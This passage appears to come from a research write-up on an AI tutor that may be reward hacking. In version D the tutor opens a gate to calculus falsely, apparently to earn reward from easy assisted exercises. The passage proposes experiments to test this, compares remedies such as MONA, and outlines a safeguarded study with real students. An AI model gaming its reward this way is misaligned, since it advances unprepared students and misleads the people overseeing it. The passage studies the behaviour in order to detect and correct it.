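Another test is to change the reward. If a calculus lesson earned only half a point when the student could not follow it, easy exercises should no longer increase the total reward, and false openings in version D should become less common. If they stayed just as common, the incentive would not explain them. Something else would have to, such as a learning algorithm that favours assisted exercises for unrelated reasons.

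Researchers can use the same set-up to compare the remedies by adding separate test items, a pessimistic guess rate or MONA's training objective to version D. For each remedy, they should report the share of false openings and how long students who know algebra wait. If they reported only false openings, a remedy that never let the gate open would look best.

A study with real students could follow if the simulation produced a clear effect. Researchers would randomly assign students to the version of the tutor from before or after its training, then give the same unaided test to everyone who passed the gate. Students who failed the test would go back to algebra before starting calculus, so that taking part did not leave them worse prepared.
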